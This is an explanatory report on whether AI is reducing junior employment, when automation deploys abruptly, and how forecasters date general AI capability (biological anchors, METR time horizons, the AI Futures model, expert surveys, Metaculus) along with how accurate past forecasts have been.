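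Comparisons between firms also conflict. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found similar differences between age groups, but changes in a firm's employment were unrelated to whether it encouraged staff to use AI. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not. The Danish result counts against the view that AI is responsible for these differences, though a firm can encourage AI without using it much. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's data offer some support for that view, because young workers' employment did worse in occupations where people tend to delegate whole tasks to AI. It had no clear relationship with how often people work on tasks together with AI.

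If AI is the cause, employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than laying off staff, since layoffs have not measurably increased. De Lima and colleagues found that the share of firms reporting job cuts because of AI was five percentage points higher than the share reporting new jobs. But 83% of the companies in the S&P Global 1200 index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, so firms were evidently cutting jobs for other reasons too. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

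### When can deployment be abrupt?

Some work avoids nearly all of these delays. For example, a small publisher that buys illustrations one at a time online can use AI for the next one without connecting it to any internal system. The publisher can see at once whether the picture is good enough and doesn't need a licensed professional to approve it. It also doesn't have to dismiss or retrain anyone, because the illustrator just doesn't get the next order. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of a stock-image marketplace where generative AI greatly increased the supply of pictures and crowded out established sellers.

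An employee with a varied job is less likely to be replaced this quickly. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) compared patents with the tasks of US occupations since the 19th century. It found that an occupation does better when new technology affects only some of its tasks, because workers can spend more time on the others. Demand for workers falls sharply when the technology covers the whole job, as automatic switching did for telephone operators. Work that clients buy by the piece is more vulnerable because AI only has to complete the order, not the seller's other tasks.

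A firm can also deploy AI abruptly once it becomes cheaper than employing people. Suppose an insurer pays $5.00 in wages to process a claim, while AI would cost $5.50, including checking. If the cost of AI falls by 20% a year, it will be $4.40 next year. The insurer will then have a reason to use AI for all its claims instead of none, even though the technology has improved no faster than before.

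Whether an industry switches suddenly depends on how much its firms' costs differ. If wages per claim range from $2.50 to $10.00 and the cost of automating a claim falls by 20% a year, that cost takes about six years to fall from the highest wage to the lowest. If wages range only from $4.50 to $5.50, it takes less than eleven months. Svanberg and colleagues found a very wide range for vision tasks because firms differ greatly in size and wages. In their simulation, which starts in 2022, half of vision work becomes worth automating by 2026 if system costs halve every year. If costs fall by only 10% a year, the share is still below half in 2042.

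A shared service can narrow these differences, because small firms no longer have to pay for their own systems. A vendor that adds the service to software firms already use also avoids some of the cost of winning customers one by one. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of Svanberg's group expect firms to automate the tasks that are already worth automating, and progress then to slow until costs fall or business models change. A new service that made many more tasks worth automating at once could start another burst. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vendors would win customers that quickly. In their simulation, automation would take decades to reach its full potential if the reach of shared services grew by 5% a year, but would be substantial within a decade if it grew by 20% a year.

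## How do forecasters arrive at dates for general machine capability?

Most forecasts of general machine capability give a date when machines could do nearly all work of some kind, ignoring the costs, reviews and licensing rules that can delay the use of AI for years. Forecasters calculate these dates from computing power or from trends in the length of tasks AI can complete, or they ask researchers and experienced forecasters for estimates.

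### Computing power

In 2020, language models could do so little useful work that forecasters had no performance trend worth extending, so Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, started from computing power. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

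Cotra assumed that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She then used several biological quantities, which she called "anchors", to estimate how many operations it would take to train a comparable machine. The smallest anchor was the number of operations a brain performs in its first 32 years, about 10²⁴ (10¹⁵ a second for 10⁹ seconds). The largest was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. In between were estimates of how much training a neural network as large as the brain would need. Cotra weighted the anchors and projected hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and companies' budgets to estimate when a large enough training run would become affordable. Her median estimate was about 2050.

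The smallest and largest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If affordable computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every two and a half years, covering that range takes more than 42 years. The date therefore depends mostly on the weights given to the anchors, which are a matter of judgement. The weakest assumption is that the brain's workload is a useful guide to machine learning. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at more than 10²⁵ operations, at least ten times the smallest anchor. GPT-4 was not transformative, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

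### From task length to automated research

Time horizons measure what models can already do, but no particular task length corresponds to general capability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) avoids this problem by modelling the automation of AI research and then what the automated researchers could build. The project is a small forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons why AI companies may automate this work before most other kinds: it is mostly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and the companies know their own work better than they know anyone else's.

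The model is built on effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The model links effective compute to METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can take over all coding once the horizon reaches a certain length. The project calls a system that can do this an automated coder, and defines it as existing when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

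Automated coders would speed up experiments, but a company would still need computing power to run them and someone to choose them. The model therefore adds research taste, the skill of picking experiments that prove worthwhile. AI that is good enough at both coding and choosing experiments becomes a superhuman AI researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. These systems would then build better successors, leading to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

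The forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows why. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours in February 2026. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of either one working year (2,000 hours) or three (6,000 hours).

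| Each doubling takes | One-year horizon | Three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | May 2028 | July 2028 |
| The same time | August 2029 | March 2030 |
| 10% more time than the last | January 2032 | July 2033 |

If doublings keep getting faster, the length of the horizon required for an automated coder has little effect on the date. The doubling times in the top row add up to no more than 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length by June 2029. If doublings get slower, the longer requirement delays the date by a year and a half.

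The historical record does not settle which row is right. METR's doubling time has fallen since 2024, which fits the top row, but a single speed-up would also explain the fall. Epoch AI attributes the recent acceleration in AI capabilities to reasoning models, which companies could introduce only once.

METR's own model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and is meant to be easier to understand and less sensitive to such choices. It extends trends in computing power and research labour. The automated share of AI research passes 99% in about 2032 and approaches 100% without reaching it. The model's weakest assumption is that automation follows a smooth curve through the last few tasks, which may take the longest to automate.

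### Uplift instead of task length

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

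An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would give an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

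The forecast's weak point is its estimate of today's uplift, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average speedup factor of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo treats a factor of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and it would put the date in spring 2030.

The project also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and guesses how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. Kokotajlo was struck that task length, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, although they tried to choose the values before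 looking at the results.

The forecasters also adjust the model's results. Lifland adds time for unknown mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data. Halstead lowers the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

### The medians of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. Three months earlier, the medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. Both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The August update made the dates only slightly earlier.

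A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. It can be much later than the most likely year, because the forecaster may leave a substantial chance that the event takes decades. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were later.

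The dates moved much earlier on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The system that Lifland and colleagues forecast for that year is narrower, since it only has to replace AI researchers.

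The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
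| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least secure. A 1.7-fold speed-up was so unlikely under the model that the simulations matching it have unusual parameter values. If METR's estimate is wrong, the filter keeps the wrong simulations. METR's range for the total speed-up is also wide. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, that range implies a speed-up from AI alone of between 1.24-fold and 2.6-fold. The date also becomes later if the simulations must match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because AI's effect grows more slowly in those simulations than in most of the others.

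Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that their modelling may contain errors. They could not firmly establish why their earlier forecasts had been wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described this pace of progress, so he thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

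### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace and colleagues' survey, gets its dates by surveying AI researchers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 of them in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the newest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, that date is 2042. According to Portfolio, the date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in 2022, so the expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

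The most recent survey answers date from December 2024, before GPT-5 and the coding agents of 2026. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and about 10% replied. It had 1,580 respondents after removing people invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less in those conferences and journals.

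Some survey respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, while others give the chance that it will be reached by certain years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. This year can hide large disagreements between respondents and depends partly on the method. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by Tom Adamczewski, applies other methods to the answers. The most doubtful assumption is that people who build AI are also good at predicting when it will reach a distant milestone.

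The 2023 survey supports that doubt. Its date for the automation of every occupation was 2116, 69 years after its date for HLMI. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some respondents were asked about tasks and others about occupations, so they were not contradicting themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI, and the gap must come mainly from the difference between the questions.

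The order of the questions may explain part of the difference between the two groups' dates. The HLMI group gave a date for all tasks immediately. The other group first dated the automation of individual occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last, before giving a date for all occupations. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and imagines ordinary office work.

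The fitted curves may also widen the gap between the two groups' 50% dates. Grace and colleagues report that the groups' dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. Suppose a respondent gives the automation of all occupations a 10% chance within 20 years and a 25% chance within 50. That person never named a year for 50%, so the date is read off the fitted curve and may be a century away.

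So neither 2047 nor 2116 is a reliable date. The change between rounds is more informative, because the questions' wording has stayed nearly the same. In the newest round, the date for all occupations is 2098, 18 years earlier than in the 2023 round, and the date for HLMI is five years earlier.

### Forecasting platforms and panels

The website Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit. One of its questions is "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,800 people was August 2028.

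For another question, about 1,900 forecasters predicted when the first "general" AI system would arrive. To qualify, a system must pass a harder Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and use suitable robotic hardware to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The median forecast was October 2032.

With precise criteria, forecasters know what would count, but the date can depend on details that have little to do with general capability. The Turing test for weakly general AI follows the rules of the Loebner Prize, a competition last held in 2019. A system could be able to meet all the criteria for years before anyone runs the required test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes the disputes over such criteria and the small number of questions that forecasting sites cover.

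The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most members of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the panel's median estimate of the chance that its members will reach this agreement before 2100 is 80%. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, is 2047.

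These dates assume the condition holds, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give only a 40% unconditional chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and their unconditional median would fall some years later.

The weakest assumption is that forecasters who succeed with elections or wars a few months away will also succeed with a new technology decades away. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts did. AI systems might eventually be better at such forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did much worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

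### What the dates refer to

The table gives the latest date from each method that is still in use.

| Event | Definition | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Companies prefer AI alone to the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| TED-AI (Lifland and colleagues) | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
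| 99% automation of AI research (METR) | AI does 99% of AI research and development | Present trends continue | About 2032 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes four tests | None | August 2028 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | One system passes four harder tests, one of them physical | None | October 2032 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panellists agree that it does | It happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
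| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| Automation of all occupations (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2098 |

Differing definitions explain some of the differences, including most of the 56 years between the last two rows. They also lead people to judge today's systems differently. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, of whom 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and respondents could reasonably disagree about how wide that range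 must be.

Definitions cannot explain other differences. TED-AI has to match the best experts, so it should arrive no earlier than AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds before 2028, while the institute's experts expect the less demanding milestone around 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and allowed for possible slowdowns. Panellists may also take some time to agree that AGI exists. These factors don't seem enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about the world, since their medians for the automated coder were two years apart although they used the same model and definition.

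Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the recent acceleration will continue. If AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 and its effect is still growing, the measured trends should steepen again during 2027. If Anthropic's gains came mainly from one large training run or from extra computing power, they should level off. Forecasters should be able to tell which is happening within a year or so if companies keep publishing comparable scores.

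Forecasters also disagree about whether AI is acquiring research taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites in the August update, Claude Opus 5 chose between research options about as well as human experts, but only on tasks with a verifiable answer. Models still did poorly in METR's test of designing evaluations, a task with no verifiable answer. In the October poll, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, which could be true even if scores on checkable tasks keep rising.

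It is also unclear how much faster research can go when some steps have to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a July 2026 report which argues that such limits could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated the research. For instance, if training each new model takes three months and the next design depends on the results, a company can produce only four generations a year, however many automated researchers it has.

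## How accurate have past forecasts of AI capability been?

It will be years before anyone can check most forecasts of general machine capability. But forecasters have also predicted narrower events, such as a score on a particular mathematics test, and the dates they gave for many of these have passed.

### Scoring a forecast

To be scored, a forecast must name a clear event and a date, and should preferably give a probability. Many forecasts don't name a clear event. Anthropic, for example, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before assessing the prediction, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

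The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It is hard to judge accuracy from such a count without knowing how likely the forecasters thought each prediction was. This record would be poor if they were nearly certain of every prediction, but normal if they gave each an even chance.

A common measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 if the event happens. One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Over many forecasts, though, about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should happen.

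Forecasters should also do better than simple rules that need no expertise, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the present trend will continue.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones and when several occupations could be automated. The table gives the date by which they gave each event an even chance of happening, so about half of the events should happen by their dates.

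| Milestone | Even chance by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Reached in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | Early 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Translate most text as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Reached by about then |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | Late 2024 | Not reached by then |
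| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Reached around 2023 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Write a book good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Almost certainly reached |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals, without help | 2059 | Disputed |

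Several of these results depend on how the milestone was worded. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but no program has won the tournament. The translation milestone requires only that a program translate "most types of text" as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. "Most types of text" is vague, but chatbots had probably reached that level by 2024. A more demanding question would have divided researchers much more. In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, nine researchers estimated how long it would take to reach an even chance of human-level translation. Their answers ranged from one year to 200, with a median of ten.

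The school essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these were programs that looked for copied text, and a newly written AI essay passes them easily. If programs that try to recognise AI writing also count, whether an essay passes depends on which program the school uses.

Truck driving counts as automated only if machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, so a few driverless trucks on one motorway would not be enough. The best-seller question does not specify how much an editor may help, and a book can be good enough for the list without appearing on it.

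The largest error was in mathematics. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The Olympiad is for school students, but its problems are hard enough that the same systems could almost certainly match the best Putnam entrants, more than twenty years before the date forecast in the survey. AI agents have also settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs. The survey's research milestone is stricter, because the machine must also choose the theorems and succeed routinely.

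The researchers were too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about mathematics. They expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before matching the best Putnam entrants, but machines seem to have matched the entrants first. The milestones also provide less evidence than the same number of independent milestones would, because one invention can make several achievable at once. For example, large language models made both the translations and the essays possible.

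### The MATH contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9% at the time.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. In log-odds, models had improved almost four times as much as expected. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt.

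When progress comes in jumps, the score on a single date is a noisy test of a forecast. The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. The best score the day before was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too optimistic if the deadline had been one day earlier.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, but that does not fully explain the error. Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without this limit, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

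Progress was faster than expected on some benchmarks, but not all. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the best score was about 68%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Models also did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse at recognising images altered to fool them.

Forecasts improved in the second year. In June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted a year earlier. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, judges that the Metaculus forecasters did about as well as he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. The contest did not allow calculators, and a commenter points out that GPT-4 reached 84.3% shortly afterwards with a tool for running code, so a small difference in the rules can change a score by almost 15 points.

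### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters to predict events in AI, climate technology and other fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual outcomes in AI.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
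|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Some superforecasters may not have followed AI news. In the tournament's first round, around July 2022, AI had just scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, yet they were 95% confident that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%.

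The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or assuming the trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. On the AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have failed badly.

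*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, between mid-2025 and spring 2026, members of the institute's later panel also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. These forecasts can't be scored until then. But forecasters who already take the available evidence into account should be as likely to revise their expectations down as up, so the increase is weak evidence that the earlier forecasts were too low.

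### Cotra's forecasts

The inputs to Cotra's biological-anchors report can already be checked, though it is too early to score its 2050 date. Scott Alexander checked them in a retrospective that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. He finds that Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but that she assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of an easier task, and she had said it was the input she was least certain about.

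Her January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year soon looked too low. After METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that she counted as taking people over eight hours at least once.

Strictly speaking, Cotra's January forecast has not failed. She gave a one-in-five chance that the result would be below about 15 hours, but the task suite she had in mind is unreliable above 16 hours, so it can barely measure the bottom of her range. METR's newer tests use different tasks. A forecast can therefore become almost impossible to score when models improve beyond what the original test can reliably measure.

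In January, Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. At those odds, AI should do five of the ten. By mid-August it had done three: finishing a Pokémon game, solving the hardest Olympiad problem and, probably, making a simple visual novel. A publishable mathematics paper might count as a fourth. She thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the count alone fits her original probabilities well. Planning a wedding, one of the harder tasks, was still far off. Cotra notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

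### Forecasts that were too early

In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and found that many put it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year of the prediction. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts. This record is a reason to distrust predicted dates that stay the same distance away as time passes, but most of these forecasters had no measured trend to extend.

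The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* made detailed predictions that could be checked within months. In February 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that takes 13 months in the scenario would take 20 months in reality.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's original model, but at only 66% of the pace on its published chart, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research scored very low. One of the scenario's authors explains on the blog Second Thoughts that this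 is mostly because the group now thinks it overestimated how much AI was helping at the start.

The overall figure also depends on how the group combines the results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%. By then the group had dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one it missed on SWE-bench, so some of the increase may come from the choice of predictions. The largest remaining error was about public attention to AI, which grew much less than the scenario assumed.

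AI has so far progressed at 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, but one of the scenario's authors, Eli Lifland, expected even slower progress. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario puts it in March 2027. Progress would have to run at less than half of the scenario's pace for 2030 to be right.

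Some Metaculus dates have also moved later. In spring 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, the site's median forecast for weakly general AI was around 2026. By July 2026, it had moved to August 2028. The earlier forecasters were probably too optimistic about when a system would meet all the criteria. But the later date does not show that AI improved more slowly than they expected, because the question also requires someone to run a particular kind of Turing test.

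### METR's trend line after March 2025

METR's trend can be tested on models released after it was published. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), which introduced time horizons, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and the doubling time at about seven months. It also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The table projects the 50-minute horizon forward to each later model's release date, using the seven-month doubling time and, for comparison, a four-month one. All the measured values come from METR's original tasks.

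| Model | Release | Predicted, 7-month doubling | Predicted, 4-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 59 minutes | 67 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 66 minutes | 82 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 78 minutes | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85 minutes | 127 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 122 minutes | 237 minutes | 289 minutes |

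Every model was above the seven-month line, and the four-month line fit much better. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already suggested that recent growth was faster than the long-term trend.

These five results are still not enough to reject the slower line. According to METR, the uncertainty in a measured horizon has usually been about a factor of two in each direction. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours, which just includes the predicted 122 minutes. The errors are also related, because all the models attempted the same tasks.

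Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence that progress has been faster than forecast. If horizons doubled every seven months, the trend would give a horizon of about two and a half hours in February 2026, or three hours starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slightly higher value on METR's newer tasks. The measured horizon was about 12 hours, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours. The paper's projection that models would reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031 now looks too late for this kind of work.

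*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) objects that METR never gave quantitative evidence against other curves. An exponential curve explained 98% of the variation in METR's original data, but a curve that later levels off can fit the same points almost as well. Results from later models show no sign of levelling off, but they do show that a forecaster who correctly expects exponential growth can still get the date wrong by assuming too long a doubling time.

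### Are benchmark forecasts too early and real-world forecasts too late?

Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue. She had predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together bring in $17 billion, but they brought in $30.5 billion. If this pattern were general, forecasters should expect benchmark gains later, and practical use earlier, than they currently do.

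A larger survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, supports only part of this. It gives the median predictions of 421 people, most of whom expected very fast progress.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
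| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer screen | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

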